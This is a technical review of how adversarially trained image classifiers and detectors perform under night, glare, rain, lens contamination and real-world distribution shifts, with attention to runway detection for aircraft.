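Night, glare, rain and a dirty lens each change an image in several ways at once. The 15 common corruptions resemble some of those changes, such as the motion blur in a long night exposure, but none reproduces a whole condition. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, argue that norm-bounded perturbations cannot model changes in weather and lighting. They and a later group tested adversarially trained networks in simulated rain, snow and darkness, mostly on small images of traffic signs. The effects of flare and lens dirt described below are inferences from how each alters the pixels.

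### Night

If a camera keeps its daytime settings in the dark and pixel values are proportional to light, each value J becomes kJ, where k is the fraction of the light that remains. When k is 0.2, a value of 200 falls to 40, a change of 160 levels, which is 20 times the usual perturbation limit of 8. The difference between neighbouring surfaces also shrinks, so the contrast of a runway edge falls from 0.3 to 0.06, as it would in fog with a transmission of 0.2. An adversarially trained network would therefore probably do badly in uncorrected darkness, as it does at low contrast.

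Cameras usually compensate for darkness. Amplifying the signal restores contrast but also amplifies sensor noise, the degradation that adversarial training helps with most. Adversarial training might therefore lower a network's accuracy with a camera that leaves night images dark and raise it with one that amplifies them.

A camera can also keep the shutter open longer, which causes motion blur. Suppose a camera has a 40° field of view across 1,024 pixels and the aircraft is pitching at 2° per second. A daytime exposure of 1/1000 of a second smears the image by 0.05 pixels, and a night exposure of 1/30 of a second smears it by 1.7 pixels. At long range, a runway marking may be no wider than that.

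Day and night images differ most in what they show. By day, a network can use the runway's surface, outline and painted markings. At night, rows of lights show where the runway is, and the aircraft's landing lights reveal the markings only at short range. Changing a dark pixel from a value of 10 to 255, to make it a runway light, is a change of 245 levels, about 30 times the adversarial training limit. Adversarial training on daytime images therefore can't teach a network to recognize a lit runway.

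If the training set included night images, adversarial training might do little harm to runway detection. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels cannot erase a bright light on a dark background, so the training would not teach the network to ignore it. Distant lights that fill only part of a pixel would be fainter and easier to miss.

### Glare

Sunlight, or its reflection from a wet runway, can exceed the highest value the sensor can record. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and added light g, the recorded value is:

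$$I = \min(1,\; J + g)$$

Suppose a runway has a value of 0.6 and the grass beside it has a value of 0.3. If g is 0.2, the values become 0.8 and 0.5, and the edge keeps its contrast. If g is 0.8, both values become 1 and the edge disappears. Many different scenes then produce the same pixels, so no training method can recover what was there. The network can only infer the runway's position from the parts of the image that are not saturated. A sunshade or a sensor that records a wider range of brightness could prevent some of this loss.

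Light reflecting between lens surfaces causes flare, which consists of a pale veil and bright discs or streaks. The veil leaves edges at full contrast until the pixels saturate. The discs and streaks can look like objects, and their edges may be tens of brightness levels strong, so training against changes of 8 levels gives little reason to expect a network to ignore them.

The sun can also reduce contrast elsewhere in the frame. Automatic exposure may darken the whole image to limit saturation, leaving the runway as faint as at dusk.

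### Rain

Falling raindrops leave thin, bright streaks, and distant rain forms a veil like haze. An adversarially trained network might handle faint streaks better because they are fine detail, but bright streaks exceed the perturbation limit many times over.

Rain also looks different to a camera on an aircraft than to one on a car. Large drops fall at about 9 metres per second. To a camera moving forward at 70 metres per second, they seem to come from about 7° above the direction of flight, so the streaks spread outwards from near the centre of the image. For a car at 14 metres per second, the angle is more than 30°, and the streaks run more steeply down the frame. Results from driving images may therefore not apply exactly to aircraft.

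Drops on the lens or its window act as tiny lenses, displacing or blurring the parts of the scene behind them. Even a small displacement is a large change by the usual measures. Moving an edge with a contrast of 0.3 by one pixel changes the values along it by 76 levels, more than nine times the limit. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three points under elastic distortion, the common corruption most similar to this effect.

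### Dirt, ice and water on the lens

A speck of dirt on the lens is far too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft, dark patch. If a fraction a of the scene's light gets past the dirt, and D is the brightness of the dirt itself, the recorded value is:

$$I = aJ + (1-a)D$$

This has the same form as the fog equation but applies to only part of the image. Thin dirt lowers the contrast within the patch, and when a is 0, the patch hides the scene completely. If a smudge covers 5% of a 1024 × 576 colour frame and changes each value there by 0.4, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 119, more than 200 times the usual limit of 0.5. The smudge stays in the same place from frame to frame, so averaging successive detections does not remove its effect.

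Opaque dirt on a lens resembles an object blocking the view. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) tested object detectors on real photographs in which something hid part of the target, and average precision fell from 40.6 to 10.0 for one detector and from 43.9 to 16.8 for another. PixMix, an augmentation method that blends unrelated patterns into the training images, raised the first detector's score only to 18.5. The obstructions were objects in the scene, not marks on the lens, and this comparison did not include adversarial training.

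Among forms of lens contamination, the common corruptions most closely match thin ice, which scatters light like frosted glass, and a film of water, which blurs the image more smoothly.

WoodScape, a driving dataset recorded with fisheye cameras, includes labels for the soiled areas of the lens. It could be used to test adversarially trained networks directly on real dirt, which would give better evidence than tests with occlusion or simulated blur.

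### Brightness, snow and blur on CIFAR-10

The table matches parts of these conditions with the simulated degradations they most resemble. The accuracies are percentages from Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, averaged over five severity levels.

| Part of the condition | Nearest simulated test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild veil from flare | Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | −6.9 |
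| Falling snow or rain streaks | Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | −0.7 |
| Film of water on the lens | Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | −2.0 |
| Rotation during a long exposure | Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | −0.7 |
| Forward motion during a long exposure | Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 |
| Slight loss of focus | Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | +6.8 |
| Thin ice on the lens | Frosted-glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | +29.1 |

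#### Why frosted-glass blur improves so much

The adversarially trained network scored between 80% and 84% under every kind of blur. The ordinary network's accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%, so the gain from adversarial training depends mainly on how badly the ordinary network did.

It did worst under frosted-glass blur. The simulation blurs the image and swaps nearby pixels at random, which scrambles fine detail but leaves larger shapes in place. This affects a network that relies on fine detail much as noise does. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to that detail.

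Yin and colleagues' results with a low-pass filter support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the filter raised accuracy under frosted-glass blur from 56.8% to 87.7% without adversarial training. Adversarial training reached only 80.2%. On ImageNet, the filter raised accuracy from 41.9% to 60.0%, so the weakness also affects larger images.

Adversarial training also reduced sensitivity to motion blur, but it lowered accuracy on clean images enough to cancel the benefit. In the results of Yin and colleagues, motion blur lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 15 points, from 96.3% to 80.8%, and the adversarially trained network's by about seven points, from 87.3% to 80.5%.

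Training directly on blur works better. When Yin and colleagues trained networks on the other corruptions, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 95.0% under defocus blur and from 56.8% to 85.0% under frosted-glass blur. Robustness to one kind of blur evidently transfers well to another, but the same procedure barely helped in fog.

Night images can contain both noise and motion blur, so the noise results alone aren't enough to choose between adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation. Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy under motion blur from 81.2% to 71.6%, while adversarial training left it almost unchanged. Yin and colleagues found a smaller drop with Gaussian augmentation, from 80.8% to 77.2%. Neither experiment tested noise and motion blur together.

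#### Why the brightness test says little about night

The brightness test hardly degrades the images. In Yin and colleagues' results, it lowered accuracy from the clean level by 1.3 points for the ordinary network and 0.2 points for the adversarially trained one. Almost all of the gap between the two networks therefore already existed on clean images.

The test also brightens images instead of darkening them, and it mostly keeps the contrast that darkness removes. It adds no noise or blur and doesn't change the content of the scene, so a good score is no evidence that a network could find a runway by its lights.

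### Traffic signs in rain, snow and darkness

Robey and colleagues tested adversarial training more directly with CURE-TSR, a large set of real and computer-generated traffic-sign images with simulated conditions at five levels. They used a small network with two convolutional layers and pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. The adversarial training had an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In one experiment, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks learned from clear signs and signs at level 2, then faced stronger versions of the same condition. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

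| Condition | Level | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| Rain | 5 | 66.9 | 60.5 |
| Snow | 3 | 86.5 | 82.9 |
| Snow | 5 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| Loss of colour | 3 | 87.9 | 84.7 |
| Loss of colour | 5 | 78.8 | 64.9 |
| Haze | 3 | 55.2 | 83.8 |
| Haze | 5 | 47.5 | 53.4 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy in rain at every level tested and made little difference in the heaviest snow. The 14-point loss on faded colours may matter at night, when camera images often lose colour.

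The gain in haze conflicts with the losses in fog on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with another experiment in the same study in which the networks trained only on clear signs. There, adversarial training lowered accuracy in haze from 57.2% to 50.9% and barely changed accuracy in rain (62.6% to 62.3%). Training on mild haze might explain the gain, but Robey and colleagues did not test that.

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on CURE-TSR with clear signs as the starting point and averaged the results of five training runs. In the heaviest rain, accuracy was 57.9% with ordinary training and 54.0% with adversarial training. Both networks did well on clear signs, so a general loss of accuracy probably does not explain the difference. In the heaviest snow, both fell below 70%. Both were badly overconfident in the heaviest rain and snow, with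 calibration errors above 30%.

In all three of these comparisons, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 6.4 points in the heaviest rain tested (or the only rain, if there was just one level). But the rain was simulated, and recognizing one sign in a tiny picture is much easier than finding a runway in a full frame.

#### Darkened signs and real changes of light

Robey and colleagues made the closest measurement to night by testing networks on artificially darkened signs. Networks trained on brighter signs classified the darkened ones with 47.6% accuracy after ordinary training and 43.6% after adversarial training. This fits the expectation that darkness acts like low contrast, although the test did not replace daytime features with lights.

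The study also tested real differences in lighting by sorting photographs by average pixel value. For German traffic signs, the networks were trained on images with an average below 40 and tested on images with an average above 170. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 34.7%. In a similar test with photographs of house numbers, it raised accuracy from 30.5% to 36.2%. Both tests used dark images for training and bright ones for testing, the reverse of using a network trained on daytime runways at night.

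### Choosing the worst weather instead of the worst pixels

Robey and colleagues kept the structure of adversarial training but changed what the adversary controls:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{z\in Z} L(\theta,\, G(x,z),\, y)\right]$$

G is a separate network that adds a condition such as rain to a clear image x, and z is a short list of numbers that controls how the condition looks. The adversary can therefore choose a difficult kind of rain, but it cannot alter pixels one by one. For most of the small images, z had two numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

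The researchers trained G on one set of clear images and another of degraded ones. G learns to split each image into a content code, which describes the sign, and a style code, which describes the conditions. It makes a rainy version of a clear sign by combining the sign's content code with a rainy style code. The two sets don't need labels or matching scenes, so a developer could use unlabelled video from flights in bad weather.

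In the heaviest rain, a network trained on the hardest of ten random versions of each image was 74.8% accurate, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training and 60.5% for adversarial training. On darkened signs, the same method reached 73.0%, even though G was trained on brightness changes in a different set of signs. The benefit depends on the quality of G, as an early version that produced only noise gave almost none.

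Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that training on the hardest versions of simulated weather often adds little over training on versions picked at random, which takes much less computation. Of the four differences in accuracy and calibration in the heaviest snow and rain, only accuracy in rain was statistically significant, at 70.2% with the search for hard versions and 66.1% without it. The benefit thus comes mostly from training on the right kind of change. Both of those networks had trained on mild rain. Training on the hardest versions of severe rain gave only 62.8%, so the strongest simulated weather is not always the best training material.

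AugMix did well in fog on CIFAR-10 but was only 29.7% accurate in the heaviest rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out its usual consistency term, which may partly explain the poor result. Even so, a method that works in one kind of weather needs to be tested separately in another.

### Photographs taken in bad weather

Adversarial training did better in a test on real photographs. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected 573 bad-weather images of vehicles, including 108 of aeroplanes, and tested a ResNet-50 classifier on them. Accuracy was 69.2% with ordinary training, 72.6% with a fast form of adversarial training and 75.2% with AugMix. On images similar to the training set, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%, while AugMix raised it to 87.6%.

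The same pattern appeared when networks estimated an object's orientation, a task closer to locating a runway. The score in bad weather rose from 49.5% to 50.9% with adversarial training and to 55.6% with AugMix. For object detectors, Zhao and colleagues found that style transfer, which repaints training photographs with artistic textures, helped more than adversarial training.

These results combine different kinds of weather, so a gain in snow could hide a loss in fog. The photographs in the collection may also differ from the training images in ways other than weather. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that a ResNet-50 was less accurate on the collection than on computer-generated weather images, and attributed the gap to other strong differences in the real photographs.

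*ACDC* (2021) separates real driving images into fog, night, rain and snow. Networks label every pixel in them as road, vehicle or another class, a task called segmentation. Networks trained on all four conditions generally did better in each one than networks trained on that condition alone, so a developer can train one network for both night and rain.

Two other studies used these images to test methods that don't involve norm-bounded adversarial training. *Cityscape-Adverse* (2024) used an image generator to edit ordinary street photographs so that they showed adverse conditions. Adding the edited photographs to the training set raised one network's nighttime segmentation score by 23.5 points. Training on a different set of synthetic images, which the paper describes as less realistic, often lowered performance.

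*Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) instead used general image alterations, chosen by how sensitive the network was to each. Its method beat the alternatives in fog, rain and snow but not at night, and it suggests using more low-light alterations. Darkened daytime runway images would still lack the runway lights, so an aircraft system's training set would also need real or realistically simulated night approaches.

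## Whether gains on simulated degradation carry over to real images

Most tests of adversarial training against fog, noise and blur use clean photographs that software has degraded. A distribution shift is called synthetic when software has altered the test images, as in these tests, and natural when the images are unmodified photographs. Simulated fog is easy to produce and lets researchers test the same scene with and without it. But real fog often comes with wet tarmac and flat light, so a network that performs well in simulated fog may still fail on a real approach.

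### Effective robustness

A network that is more accurate on familiar images is usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too, so a high score in a robustness test may only mean that the network is good in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, corrects for this with a measure called effective robustness. It is the amount by which a network's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

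$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β is the shifted accuracy typical for a given standard accuracy, based on a line fitted to networks without special robustness training.

Suppose ordinary networks with 80% accuracy on clear photographs typically score 70% on real hazy ones, and those with 65% typically score 50%. Suppose also that adversarial training changes an 80% network's accuracy to 65% on clear photographs and 56% on hazy ones. Its effective robustness is +6 points, the difference between its 56% on hazy photographs and the 50% typical of ordinary networks with the same accuracy on clear ones.

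But the same network without adversarial training would have scored 70% in haze. Taori and colleagues call this difference relative robustness, and here it is 56 − 70, or −14 points. They consider a training method useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive. Relative robustness matters more for a landing system, but effective robustness shows whether adversarial training might become worthwhile if it reduced accuracy on clear images by less.

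### Tests on unmodified photographs and video

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Of these, 78 had ordinary training and 86 had robustness training, such as adversarial training or augmentation. The synthetic tests included simulated corruptions and projected gradient descent attacks. The natural tests included ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Other natural tests used frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

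Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on most of the natural tests very well, and few robustness methods raised a network's accuracy above the fitted line. The researchers then calculated the correlation between robustness in the synthetic tests and effective robustness in the natural ones. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

| Real test images | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
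|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Corruption robustness predicted networks' performance better on video than on photographs, possibly because video frames often contain motion blur and compression artifacts. Even so, it accounted for only 37% and 27% of the variation between networks on the two video datasets. Robustness to adversarial attacks predicted performance poorly on all four datasets.

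A detector on an aircraft also needs to give consistent answers from one frame to the next. Taori and colleagues tested this by counting a network as correct only if it was right on every similar frame near a chosen one, up to 20 frames in all. Adversarially trained networks were steadier than their accuracy would predict, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust. But among ResNet-50 networks, the adversarially trained ones were right less often on average than the ordinary network, with an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points on the two datasets.

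The correlations for individual corruptions differ widely:

| Simulated test | Single frames, ImageNet-Vid | Single frames, YTBB | Worst nearby frame, ImageNet-Vid | Worst nearby frame, YTBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Low contrast | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
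| Fog | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.59 | −0.56 |

Networks that did well in simulated fog tended to be less consistent between frames. Much of this pattern probably comes from the adversarially trained networks, which are consistent between frames but weak in fog. A developer therefore can't use a fog score in place of a consistency test.

A correlation also does not show that training on a corruption would help. Networks trained on blur or brightness changes gained little effective robustness on the new photographs. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy on single YTBB frames by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0, but neither helped consistently on the other natural tests. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several of them, and those gains were small.

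Adversarial training had one clear success, on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet objects. An adversarially trained network with layers that filter noise from its internal values scored 5.7 points higher there than its ordinary counterpart.

The lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks explains much of their negative relative robustness on video. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, found that this accuracy gap has shrunk in recent models but is still substantial, especially on harder datasets. Newer networks might therefore do better on the video tests than the 2020 networks did.

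None of these natural tests isolates weather or darkness. They are good evidence against assuming that gains on synthetic images carry over to real ones, but they cannot show whether the losses in simulated fog also occur in real fog. Zhao and colleagues' bad-weather photographs, on which adversarial training helped, are more relevant to that question but mix several kinds of weather.

### Choosing simulated tests that predict better

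The standard corruptions may be a poor guide to real images partly because they are an unbalanced selection. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorted 40 simulated corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts and colour distortions, based on whether training on one corruption made a network robust to another. Across 21 networks, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they were from the same group and 0.10 if they were from different groups. A network's robustness to noise is therefore a very weak predictor of its robustness to changes in lighting.

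The researchers then generated many test sets from these groups and compared them with five collections of natural images. The average correlation with the natural collections was 0.668 for test sets with six corruptions from only two groups, 0.716 for those with one corruption from each of the six groups, and 0.748 for those with three from each. ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark, had a correlation of 0.702. Giving some groups more corruptions than others made the predictions worse.

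The balanced sets predicted robustness to drawings, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs better than ImageNet-C did, but they were slightly worse predictors for ObjectNet and clearly worse for ImageNetV2 (0.785 compared with 0.857).

The 0.857 seems to contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and ImageNetV2. The main reason is probably that Laugros and colleagues measured the raw drop in accuracy without correcting for how accurate each network was to begin with. More accurate networks may lose fewer points on both tests. The networks they compared range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 trained on extra data, and Taori and colleagues list accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2% for networks of those kinds, although Laugros and colleagues state that their networks had similar accuracy on ordinary images.

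Balancing the groups still makes sense for aircraft, because the extra noise tests in the standard benchmark favour adversarial training. But none of the five natural collections is a weather set, so nobody has shown that a balanced selection predicts performance in real fog or rain.

According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), one network's advantage over another may not hold when the same shift in the data becomes only slightly stronger. A detector that outperforms another at 3,000 metres of visibility could fall behind it at 2,000 metres, so a developer should test at many levels of severity.

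### Reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can also increase a network's reliance on spurious features. A spurious feature is a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in the training images but does not determine it, such as water behind a seabird. A core feature, such as the shape of the bird, determines the answer.

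Their argument starts with a linear model, which predicts a number y by multiplying each feature in x by a weight in θ and adding the results. An attacker who can change the features by at most ε can raise the squared error to:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm ‖θ‖_q. For ℓ2 attacks this is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of their absolute values.

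Suppose a core feature and a background feature always have the same value in the training images. A model that gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0 then makes the same predictions on those images as a model that gives each a weight of 0.5. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, so ℓ2 adversarial training favours using the background.

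An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the prediction by ε in both cases, because it can change both features by up to ε at once. But if the background feature is always three times as large as the core feature, the model can make the same prediction with a weight of only one third on the background, which limits the attacker to a shift of 0.33ε. So ℓ∞ training increases reliance on the background only when the background signal is larger than the core signal.

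#### Experiments with swapped backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained with ℓ2 attacks and ten with ℓ∞ attacks. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds and compared accuracy on backgrounds from the same class of object with accuracy on backgrounds from a random class. Nine of the ℓ2 networks and five of the ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did. The ResNet-50 trained with ℓ2 attacks of radius 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

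Another test used land birds and water birds, which appeared on their usual background in 95% of the training images. Putting the birds on the wrong background hurt all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks more than it hurt ordinary networks. In both tests, the harm generally grew with the perturbation radius.

This problem did not appear on ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark. Accuracy there was roughly the same fraction of clean-image accuracy across the networks, presumably because noise and blur leave the usual background in place. On ObjectNet, which changes the background, adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower clean accuracy would explain. Taori and colleagues likewise found a negative correlation between attack robustness and performance on ObjectNet. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so the background may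 not explain the whole loss.

#### When adversarial training reduces the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that the opposite effect can also occur. They studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature, varying how often the spurious feature agreed with the label and how clearly each feature separated the two classes.

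They made the problem tractable by training one classifier on clean data, using it to generate perturbed data, and training a second classifier on the result. They then measured accuracy on a test set in which the spurious feature was no longer informative. With ℓ∞ perturbations, accuracy could improve when the spurious correlation in the training data was moderate, or when it was very strong but the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could reduce accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate.

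This revises the claim about ℓ∞ training more than the one about ℓ2 training. Moayeri and colleagues had found that ℓ∞ training does this kind of harm only when the spurious feature is larger, and Wang and colleagues identify conditions in which it helps. Standard adversarial training gave similar results to Wang and colleagues' two-step version. But they experimented only on synthetic data with two features, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features in real images are. The background-swapping experiments are still the better evidence for photographs.

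#### A runway detector that relies on terrain

None of these experiments used aircraft images, so their relevance to runway detection is an inference. If flat green fields surround most of the runways in a training set, a detector could learn to use the fields as a cue, and that cue would fail at a desert airport or after snow.

Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks would probably strengthen a model's reliance on the surrounding terrain to identify a runway. The terrain fills most of the frame, so an attacker would have to spread a limited ℓ2 budget over many pixels to disguise it. With ℓ∞ attacks, the effect might depend on distance. Far from the airport, the runway covers only a few pixels and the terrain may be the easier cue, so training could increase reliance on it. On short final approach, the runway's outline and markings are large and clear, so the same training might reduce that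 reliance.

The effect could be weaker in a detector than in a classifier, because a detector has to draw a tight box around the runway, and the terrain alone does not show exactly where its edges are.

A developer could check by pasting runways into the surroundings of both similar and very different airports, then comparing average precision. Testing at airports left out of the training set would also help, if their terrain differs from the terrain in training.

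A network can score well under attack and still have the problem. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight colour tint that usually matched the class, and networks became more accurate under attack as long as the test images kept the tint. A runway detector that relies on terrain could similarly do well under attack at familiar airports and badly at new ones.

### Attacks on images that are already degraded

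An attacker could also strike in bad weather, so it matters whether a network still resists attacks under a distribution shift. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust networks under attack on images from 23 shifted datasets, including the 15 common corruptions and several collections of natural images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy under attack fell by 18 points on average on the shifted images. It fell by 30 points in fog and 32 points at low contrast, compared with 9 points under Gaussian noise.

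The noise result has exceptions. One defence lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, so even there a developer cannot rely on the average.

The table compares a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the most attack-resistant network in the CIFAR-10 results and with two methods designed for corrupted images. The shifted scores weight natural collections and simulated corruptions equally.

| Network | Clean | Shifted | Clean, under attack | Shifted, under attack |
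|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Most attack-resistant network | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| Method of Kireev and colleagues | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The methods designed for corruptions were the most accurate on shifted images but had almost no resistance to attacks at the usual radius of 8/255.

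Li and colleagues found that, for most shifts, a network's accuracy on attacked ordinary images predicted its accuracy on attacked shifted images almost linearly. The linear fit was weaker for fog, low contrast and noise. On ImageNet, the slope for fog was only about 0.1, so a ten-point gain in accuracy on attacked clear images came with a gain of roughly one point on attacked foggy images. If the general trend held, a network that resisted every attack on ordinary ImageNet images would still classify only about 43% of attacked images correctly across the shifted datasets. That extrapolates far beyond any existing network, and they found a few training methods that might beat the trend. But the fog slope suggests that more of the usual adversarial training would do little to protect an aircraft from attacks in fog.

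### A gain on real bird recordings

Adversarial training has improved sound classification under a large natural shift in the recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird. They tested the networks on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, which contain background noise and overlapping calls. The networks processed each recording as a spectrogram, an image of how the strength of each pitch changes over time.

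Across seven field collections, adversarial training raised mean average precision (where 1 is perfect) from 0.38 to 0.41 for one type of network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. In one collection with heavy background noise, it raised the better network's score from 0.25 to 0.32. Where ordinary training already scored 0.68, adversarial training added almost nothing. These are gains in relative robustness, since the adversarially trained networks did better than ordinarily trained ones on the same real recordings.

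The gains tended to be larger where the field recordings differed more from the training set. The correlation was 0.43 for attacks on the network's answers and 0.75 for attacks on its internal representation. With only seven collections, neither correlation is strong evidence.

The training method also perturbed the network's weights, which ordinary training did not, so some of the improvement may not come from the altered inputs. The improvement also did not depend on strong resistance to attacks, since an attack on the network's answers at half the training radius still reduced every network's robustness score to below 0.01, where 1 means no loss.

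The result shows that adversarial training can help on real, unaltered data. Wind, traffic and differences between microphones may affect a spectrogram in somewhat the same way that sensor noise affects a photograph. The bird recordings therefore give more reason to expect a gain with a noisy aircraft camera than on a landing approach in fog.

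## Evidence from aircraft and runway detectors

Most adversarial training experiments have used classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. An aircraft's detector also has to draw a box around each object. No published study appears to have adversarially trained a detector for aviation and reported results by weather condition. The nearest evidence comes from adversarially trained detectors for everyday and driving photographs, and from tests of ordinarily trained aircraft and runway detectors on degraded images.

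### How detection differs from classification

A detector can miss an object, report one that is not there, or put the box in the wrong place. Researchers usually count a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The detector also gives each box a confidence score. Accepting boxes with lower scores finds more objects but adds false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off on a scale from 0 to 100 by averaging the share of accepted boxes that are correct as the detector finds more of the objects.

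Position errors matter most for small objects. From 6 kilometres away on a 3° approach, a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long appears about 7 pixels wide and 16 high to a camera with a 60° field of view across 1,024 pixels. If the predicted box is off by one pixel both sideways and vertically, the intersection over union falls to 0.67. From 1 kilometre, the same error leaves it at 0.91. Blur or noise that shifts a box by one pixel could therefore spoil a distant detection but barely affect a near one.

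A detector's training loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{det}} = L_{\text{cls}} + w\,L_{\text{loc}}$$

L_cls measures errors in the labels, L_loc measures errors in the position of the boxes, and w sets the balance between them. An attacker can try to raise either loss. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* explains that attacking the sum works poorly because the pixel changes that raise one loss can partly cancel those that raise the other. Its method makes two altered copies of each image, one to raise each loss, and trains on the copy with the higher total loss.

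### Adversarially trained detectors under common corruptions

That method, which improved AP under all 15 common corruptions, uses AdvProp's separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images and a very small perturbation radius, mostly 1 (presumably one grey level out of 255). Its good results come from mild adversarial training, so they do not show how a detector trained to resist attacks at 8/255 would perform in fog.

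The benefit depended on the detector's size. The 2.7-point gain on corrupted images came from the second largest of six detectors. With the same type of attack, the smallest gained only 0.7 points on corrupted images and lost 0.3 on clean ones. This matters because aircraft tend to run lightweight models on their limited computing hardware, as Chen and Chu (2024) point out in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*.

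Detection of distant aircraft and runways might also improve less than average, because most of the improvement on clean images came from medium and large objects. For small objects, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.9, depending on the detector.

Training with attacks on the labels produced more robust detectors than training with attacks on box positions. For the second largest detector, label attacks improved results on corrupted images by 2.5 points and box attacks by 1.6. The paper suggests that corruptions harm detection mainly by making objects hard to recognize, rather than by displacing the boxes.

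Developers usually build a detector by taking a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on the new task. An AdvProp classifier was clearly better than an ordinary one on corrupted images, but detectors fine-tuned from the two performed about equally well. A developer who wants a robust runway detector would therefore need to use adversarial examples when training it on runway images.

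#### A loss in fog and snow on driving images

In *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*, Kotyan and Vargas (2023) trained the Faster R-CNN detector on driving images and an adversarial copy of each, made with projected gradient descent. They added a contrastive loss, which pulls the network's internal representations of an image and its copy together and pushes those of different images apart. The table gives average precision (AP) for some of the 19 corruptions they tested.

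| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.0 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Defocus blur | 27.9 | 37.5 |
| Spatter on the lens | 32.9 | 45.4 |
| Low contrast | 32.1 | 46.1 |
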